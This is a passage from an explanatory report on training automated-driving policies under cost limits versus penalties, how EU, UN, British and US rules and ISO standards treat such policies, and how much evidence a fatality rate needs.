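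Results also vary so much between training runs that a study with few runs can easily be misleading. Among the ten Hard policies trained without CLIP, average cost ranged from 57 to 357. On Medium, one policy averaged 17.0 and the other four averaged between 193 and 255, so a team that trained only the first would have concluded that PPO-Lagrangian keeps its limit.

CLIP's apparent effect depends on the baseline. In the racing test, CLIP appeared harmful when compared with a version of PPO-Lagrangian without CLIP that had an average cost of 10.7, but helpful when compared with another that had an average cost of 108.6. These two baselines differed in the number of learning updates per batch, the starting value of λ and the random seeds.

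Unfamiliar roads can add further violations. In MetaDrive's experiments with ordinary reinforcement learning, policies trained on a single map did much worse on new ones, and training on more maps reduced crashes and departures from the road. The policies in the September study exceeded their cost limit even during training, so unfamiliar roads don't explain those violations. Their costs could well be higher on roads from outside the pool.

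### Limits compared with well-tuned penalties

None of these experiments compares a cost limit with a well-tuned penalty. Tetteh and Fleming compare two versions of a limit, and their returns suggest that both also had a penalty of 5 per unsafe step in the reward. MetaDrive's benchmark compares penalties with limits, but its developers left more careful reward design to later work. If they subtracted the cost from the reward without scaling it, one step of collision cancelled the reward for only a metre of progress, so it isn't surprising that SAC with a penalty had more violations.

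The 2022 merging study by Kamran and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison of penalties and cost limits, but they didn't retune the penalty-based reward when the traffic changed. A fair comparison would try a range of penalties, tune the cost-limit method's step sizes just as much, and train at least ten policies with each method. It would then compare crash rates between policies that complete the same share of their routes, on roads neither method used in training.

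## What regulators and safety standards ask for

None of the main regulatory regimes for automated driving specifies which objective a manufacturer must train a policy on, and experiments haven't settled whether a cost limit works better than a well-tuned penalty. The limit might seem to suit regulation better, because an official could probably write a maximum crash rate into law and check it separately from any measure of progress. Some rules do contain requirements of that kind, but the regimes' most detailed requirements look more like fixed rules than limits on an average.

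The rules apply to an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. A learned policy may be a small part of that system or nearly all of it.

### The European Union

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area, on a fixed route or in a car park.

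The ADS must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it must not raise the overall risk to occupants and other road users above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This general standard resembles a limit on average cost, set at the level of human driving.

The regulation requires the manufacturer to define acceptance criteria, much as the designer of a CMDP chooses the limit d. The criteria must take account of accident data, competent and careful human driving, and the state of the technology. The best-known number in the regulation, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation (one death in ten million hours), appears in a footnote as an indicative figure, not a legal limit. A manufacturer can use a different measure if it can show that the result is still free of unreasonable risk.

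The regulation also sets requirements for particular situations, and these apply every time. The ADS must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has just cut in. At up to 60 km/h, it must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. If another vehicle cuts in, the ADS must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is above a threshold. The regulation's table of thresholds follows this formula:

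> threshold = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

- v is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle.
- β is the car's maximum braking, which the regulation takes as 6 m/s² for most vehicles.
- ρ is the time the car needs to start braking, taken as 0.1 seconds.
- τ is the time it then needs to reach full braking, taken as 0.3 seconds.

At a closing speed of 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, the threshold is 0.69 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds. The ADS must avoid the collision if the other vehicle cuts in at least about 8 metres ahead and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. For a shuttle with standing passengers, the regulation assumes braking of only 2.4 m/s², which doubles the distance to about 16 metres.

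A single avoidable collision breaks this requirement, so it is closer to a state-wise constraint than to a limit on average cost. Its arithmetic resembles that of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the regulation doesn't require a separate component to enforce it. A manufacturer could use a learned policy, a planner or a filter, as long as the finished vehicle avoids such collisions.

### Where a simple cost function conflicts with the EU rules

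If a pedestrian or cyclist crosses from behind an obstruction and the ADS cannot avoid a collision, the regulation requires it to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. A car that brakes from 50 to 30 km/h before impact has 36% of its original kinetic energy when it hits the pedestrian. If every collision has the same cost, however, the policy gains nothing by braking once a collision is certain. Training it to brake in this situation requires a cost that depends on impact speed, or a separate rule.

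When an automated driving system (ADS) fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, it must perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings the vehicle to a stop in the safest possible place. On many roads that place is the hard shoulder. If the designer's map excludes the shoulder from the drivable area, the cost function counts the required manoeuvre as an off-road event and may keep adding cost while the car stays there.

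Under the regulation, the ADS also may not put its occupants' lives ahead of lives outside the vehicle, and its collision-avoidance strategy should account for how vulnerable other road users are. Lian and colleagues' severity measure counts only the automated car's change of speed. A manufacturer that used it would struggle to defend the resulting behaviour to an approval authority unless it also gave cyclists extra priority, as Lian and colleagues did. Li and Okhrin's measure fits the regulation better because it counts harm to everyone in the scene.

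The application form has a heading for a description of the software architecture and the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". A manufacturer could describe its training method there, and an assessor might ask about the reward and the costs. The form also has a place for validation results and their uncertainty, but no entry for a training objective.

The EU requires something close to zero collisions in one setting, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules that require the car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path and to stay at or below 30 km/h. A slow car in a car park can nearly always stop in time, whereas a zero-collision limit on an open road can keep a car from moving at all. The manufacturer specifies the safety distance,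 the matching top speed and the smallest road user the system can detect, while the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for the tests. The amendment leaves the indicative fatality rate unchanged.

### The United Nations regulations

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists while a person stays ready to take over. The regulation forbids these systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It also sets minimum following distances, such as 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres, at 60 km/h. A minimum distance is easier to apply as a fixed rule than as an average, because a car that keeps 40 metres half the time and 14 metres the other half still averages 27.

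The newer UN rules cover a much wider range of vehicles and roads. The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted them on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two agreements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for countries in the other agreement, including the United States.

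Regulation 185 was not yet in force in the autumn of 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put entry into force roughly a month away, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a longer timetable. The Secretary-General notified the countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation becomes binding six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Individual countries can also opt out.

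The global regulation takes effect through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin adopting some or all of it, but can give written notice that it is unable to do so. (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US regulator for vehicle safety.)

Both texts require an ADS to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They put most of the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must run an audited safety management system, show that its test environments are credible, monitor its vehicles after sale and submit a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests,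 according to meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The comparison with a human driver can be interpreted in different ways. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* calls the competent and careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and does not presume that any one way of applying it is better than another. A manufacturer could compare crash rates or reactions in a set of difficult scenarios. A cost limit fits a comparison of crash rates more naturally, and a state-wise rule fits a comparison of reactions.

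This neutrality may not last, as Japan proposed in October 2026 that the drafting group consider whether end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions, need their own requirements. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists concerns that it is hard to explain such a model's decisions, reproduce its behaviour and find the cause of an accident. These concerns apply equally to policies trained with a cost limit and those trained with a penalty, because both are neural networks. If the concerns lead to new requirements, these would probably most favour using a separate rule that an investigator can read.

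At another meeting that month, the Netherlands suggested instead regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's own processes for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, and avoiding tests designed for AI products. An auditor could then ask who chose the cost limit and on what evidence, but would not require the manufacturer to set one.

### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously "safely and legally". A vehicle travels safely if it meets an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low.

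The second part is close to a probabilistic constraint, since it limits a risk without requiring perfection. It also covers more than the usual cost signal. Running a red light at an empty junction is an infraction, even if the car hits nothing and stays on the road. A manufacturer that wanted its training costs to follow the Act would also have to count traffic offences.

The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. They must write it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that these vehicles will improve road safety in Great Britain. Both aims concern overall safety, and the Act leaves the details to the statement. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

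Neither aim requires a particular kind of training. A policy trained with a fixed crash penalty could meet both aims, and training under a badly chosen cost limit could produce a policy that doesn't.

### The United States

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and regulators don't approve a new type of car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. Most of the standards concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and they don't cover how an automated driving system decides to drive.

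Stillman, in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, reported in July 2026 that NHTSA would seek comment on "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants standards for driving behaviour that are objective enough that a manufacturer "can know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". Under the UN's approach, by contrast, a manufacturer has to persuade an authority with a safety case. US officials hope to finish the requirements before the end of President Trump's term.

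Tests of single competencies would probably encourage manufacturers to check behaviour situation by situation. A limit on average cost could still guide training, but the average would be weak evidence that the car could pass each test. A car might have a low average cost because it rarely meets roadworks, and then fail the roadworks test.

On 30 July, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia to gather data for the first performance standards. The agency also began updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the planned topics include behavioural competencies, safety cases, work zones and interactions with emergency responders. NHTSA is taking comments until 31 July 2027, so manufacturers are unlikely to have final guidance soon.

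On the same day, NHTSA allowed the robotaxi company Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, even though they don't meet certain requirements in eight federal standards. Those standards cover matters such as windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, according to the law firm Hunton (2026), so in granting the exemption NHTSA did not find that Zoox's driving software meets a performance standard. One condition of the exemption does concern the software. It lets NHTSA issue operating authorisations that can expand as the system matures. If NHTSA widened a service only after a good record on the road, that requirement would act as a limit outside training.

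In a letter on 8 July, NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders, according to a Holland & Knight briefing published by Mondaq (2026). Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and threatened enforcement, but it set no performance standard. It asked developers to bring solutions to meetings it would schedule by the end of July.

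The AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill Representative Kevin Mullin introduced in Congress, would go further. It would let authorities order automated vehicles to keep out of an area for up to 72 hours during an emergency, and operators would have two minutes to comply. A policy can't learn the locations of future emergencies in training, so another part of the system would have to receive the order and change the route or block the policy's actions. If the bill passed, it would be a fairly clear case of the law requiring a rule outside the learned objective.

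### What the engineering standards ask for

Manufacturers use engineering standards to build the arguments that regulators examine. The standards divide the problem partly by cause.

ISO 26262 deals with hazards caused by faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. For each hazard, such as a car swerving because a steering sensor failed, engineers rate how severe the injuries could be, how often a car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous, and how easily someone could keep control. A driverless car usually gets the worst rating for control because nobody is there to take over. The three ratings together determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The engineers then write safety goals, derive hardware and software requirements from them, and keep evidence that each requirement was met.

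For level D, the standard gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target excludes a learned policy's bad decisions, which can happen while every component is working. So although the target rate is a tenth of the EU's indicative figure, meeting it does not show that a car is ten times as safe as it needs to be.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which means hazards that arise without a fault. For example, a camera may work perfectly while a network fails to recognise a bus's flashing lights as a reason to stop. Engineers have to reduce the risk from known conditions that trigger such errors and search for unknown ones. They must also define acceptance criteria and show that the remaining risk meets them. NHTSA's term "functional insufficiency" comes from this field, and the EU regulation uses similar language to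 define operational safety.

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should contain. The developer states claims, explains why the evidence supports them, and covers each topic on a long list or justifies leaving it out. The developer also chooses indicators to monitor after launch, which can help detect when a claim no longer holds. An assessor independent of the development team reviews the safety case. The standard does not set an acceptable crash rate.

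ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this kind of reasoning to AI components. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the component from those of the vehicle, justify their data, analyse likely errors, test the trained model and plan how to monitor it. In such an argument, a developer could cite a cost limit as one measure taken during development, but would still need evidence of how the finished policy behaves.

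None of the four standards calls for training with a constraint. ISO 26262 gives some practical support to fixed rules, because it lets engineers divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts. A designer can put the strictest requirements on a small, simple checker and weaker ones on a complex planner. A cost limit can't replace the checker, because λ and d are used only during training, not when the car drives. But the checker can also make errors without a fault, for example when its sensors miss a cyclist, and ISO 21448 covers those errors.

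### How a separate cost record helps

A manufacturer with a separate cost signal can trace a safety requirement through to the results. For the hazard "the car hits a pedestrian", it can link the requirement on how often this may happen to the line of code that detects it, the number of detections in testing and the reports from the road. Anyone who did this for MetaDrive would have found that its cost function was missing a pedestrian test. The same gap is harder to notice in the default reward, because a low return can have many causes.

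An auditor needs a count of each kind of event, which the total cost doesn't provide. A useful record gives the type of event, the impact speed, the software version and the definition the simulator used to count the event.

The EU regulation requires an approved vehicle to record each collision it detects, the start and end of each emergency operation, and each minimal risk manoeuvre, along with the date, position and software version. The vehicle doesn't have to record leaving the road as a separate event. If a car drifts onto an empty verge and returns without starting an emergency manoeuvre, the simulator's cost signal counts the event, but the required record may omit it. A manufacturer that wants to compare its simulator with its vehicles should therefore record off-road events as well.

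Keeping the safety limit separate from the performance reward also makes changes easier to review. An engineer who changes a reward may not realise that this changes how much performance the car will give up to avoid a crash, as it did in the three-behaviour example. With a separate limit, the safety target stays in its own document, and someone outside the product team can be responsible for it. The manufacturer still has to test the new policy, because trained policies often exceed their limits.

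Most of these benefits come from the record of events and don't require constrained training. A simulator can count collisions whether a policy learns from a penalty or a planner follows fixed rules. The manufacturer can then set an acceptable event rate and reject any version that exceeds it. A regulator who wants traceable events therefore has good reason to ask for the record, but much less reason to require training with a Lagrange multiplier.

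### Converting a limit into a rate

The limit used by Li, Kooij and Spaan permits one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes. If each episode lasts 60 seconds, this is:

> 0.001 events per minute × 60 = 0.06 events per hour

At that rate, the car has an event about every 17 hours. The EU's indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours, a rate 600,000 times lower.

The limit and the EU figure count different events over different kinds of driving, so the factor doesn't mean that the simulated car is 600,000 times too dangerous. The limit counts collisions and departures from the road or onto the wrong side, most of which would kill nobody. The EU figure counts deaths, so one crash that kills five people counts five times. Each simulated episode also puts the car straight into a left turn across traffic or an overtaking manoeuvre, while an hour of real service includes long uneventful stretches.

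To convert one rate into the other, a manufacturer would need to know how often these situations occur in real driving and what share of the events would be fatal. If one event in 600,000 killed one person, and the simulated traffic were otherwise representative, the two rates would match. The Delft experiments weren't designed to estimate the share of fatal events, and it can't be estimated from a cost that is the same for every event.

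### How much evidence a fatality rate needs

Suppose deaths occur independently at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, a manufacturer needs enough hours without a death that a system at exactly r would have had only a 5% chance of doing as well:

> e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20) ÷ r ≈ 3.0 ÷ r

With r at one in ten million, T is about 30 million hours. If one person dies during the test, T rises to about 47 million hours.

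Even a system that is safer than required can easily fail this test.

| True rate of deaths | Chance of no death in 30 million hours |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million hours | 5% |
| 1 in 20 million hours | 22% |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 74% |

A system twice as safe as the indicative figure would fail more than three-quarters of the time, and one ten times as safe would still fail about a quarter of the time.

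No manufacturer can realistically collect this evidence before approval. The EU's scheme for small series allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. If 1,500 vehicles each drove 12 hours a day, they would need more than four and a half years to reach 30 million hours, and they would have to start again if a software update changed the driving enough to make the old record irrelevant. This is why the regulation accepts other measures and combines documents, audits, tests and reports from vehicles on the road.

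The simulated limit is far cheaper to check. About 3,000 episodes without an event, or 50 hours of simulated driving, would show with 95% confidence that the event rate is below one in 1,000. (The Delft team tested each policy on 2,000 episodes. Even a perfect result would only have shown a rate below 1.5 in 1,000.)

Simulating more hours doesn't close the gap between the two. At 50 km/h, the 1.6 billion kilometres in Apple's self-play study would take about 32 million hours, slightly more than the 30 million required by the EU figure. But those hours can't replace hours in which a finished system shares the road with people, because the policy was still changing as it trained and the traffic was made up of copies of itself.

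Meeting a limit in simulation is evidence about the road only to the extent that the manufacturer can show that the simulator's roads, sensors and road users behave enough like real ones. A simulator can overstate or understate the risk. In the Delft team's highway simulator, for example, other vehicles changed lanes instantly and without signalling, so a policy might crash less often among real drivers. The EU and UN rules both require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible, and EU assessors can run their own checks on the finished vehicle.

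Regulators are also considering events that happen more often than deaths. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a paper for the October 2026 UN meeting in which the European Commission tested warning measures on recorded driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

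Such measures are much better than guessing and could reveal a problem before anyone dies. But crashes are so rare that even a good measure will produce many false alarms, and a car's score can improve without the car becoming safer. If a manufacturer trained a policy to keep a longer distance and then used distance as evidence of safety, it would mostly be checking whether the training had worked.

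### Construction zones and school buses

Two of Waymo's problems show what a count of collisions and off-road events could miss. Stillman reports that the company recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. These failures are useful for checking a cost function, but they aren't evidence for or against any training method because they don't show how Waymo trained its software.

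Suppose a simulated car enters a lane closed for roadwork at 100 km/h, drives between the cones without touching anything, and leaves at the other end. If the map was drawn before the roadwork began, the lane still counts as drivable, so the car has a cost of zero and earns its full reward for progress. The car can also pass a stopped school bus with a cost of zero, as long as no child steps out.

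More testing won't correct this. If the car makes one of these errors in every tenth episode but never hits anything or leaves the mapped road, it can complete 3,000 episodes without a recorded event. That result correctly shows, with 95% confidence, that its rate of collisions and off-road events is below one in 1,000, but it doesn't measure how often the car makes these errors.

A designer could add a cost for entering a closed lane and another for passing a bus with its stop signal out. The simulator would then need varied roadworks, including badly placed cones and workers who wave traffic through, or the policy might learn only one layout. The cost function would also need exceptions, because a car that follows a worker's hand signals into a lane marked as closed is driving correctly. The EU regulation requires an ADS to interact safely with road maintenance workers and police.

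A fixed rule would need the same exceptions, and it depends on the car recognising the cones or the bus. But after a failure, it lets the operator forbid a whole class of road at once, without waiting for engineers to retrain the policy. Waymo's suspension of freeway service had this effect.

Regulators have listed some hazards that a cost function should include. The EU regulation covers roadworks, accidents, emergency vehicles and traffic officers, and NHTSA's letter adds flares, smoke and fire. A designer can check whether the cost function and the simulator cover each hazard, then decide whether to add a cost, write a fixed rule or keep the car away from that situation. Hazards missing from these lists will have to come from reports on vehicles already in service.
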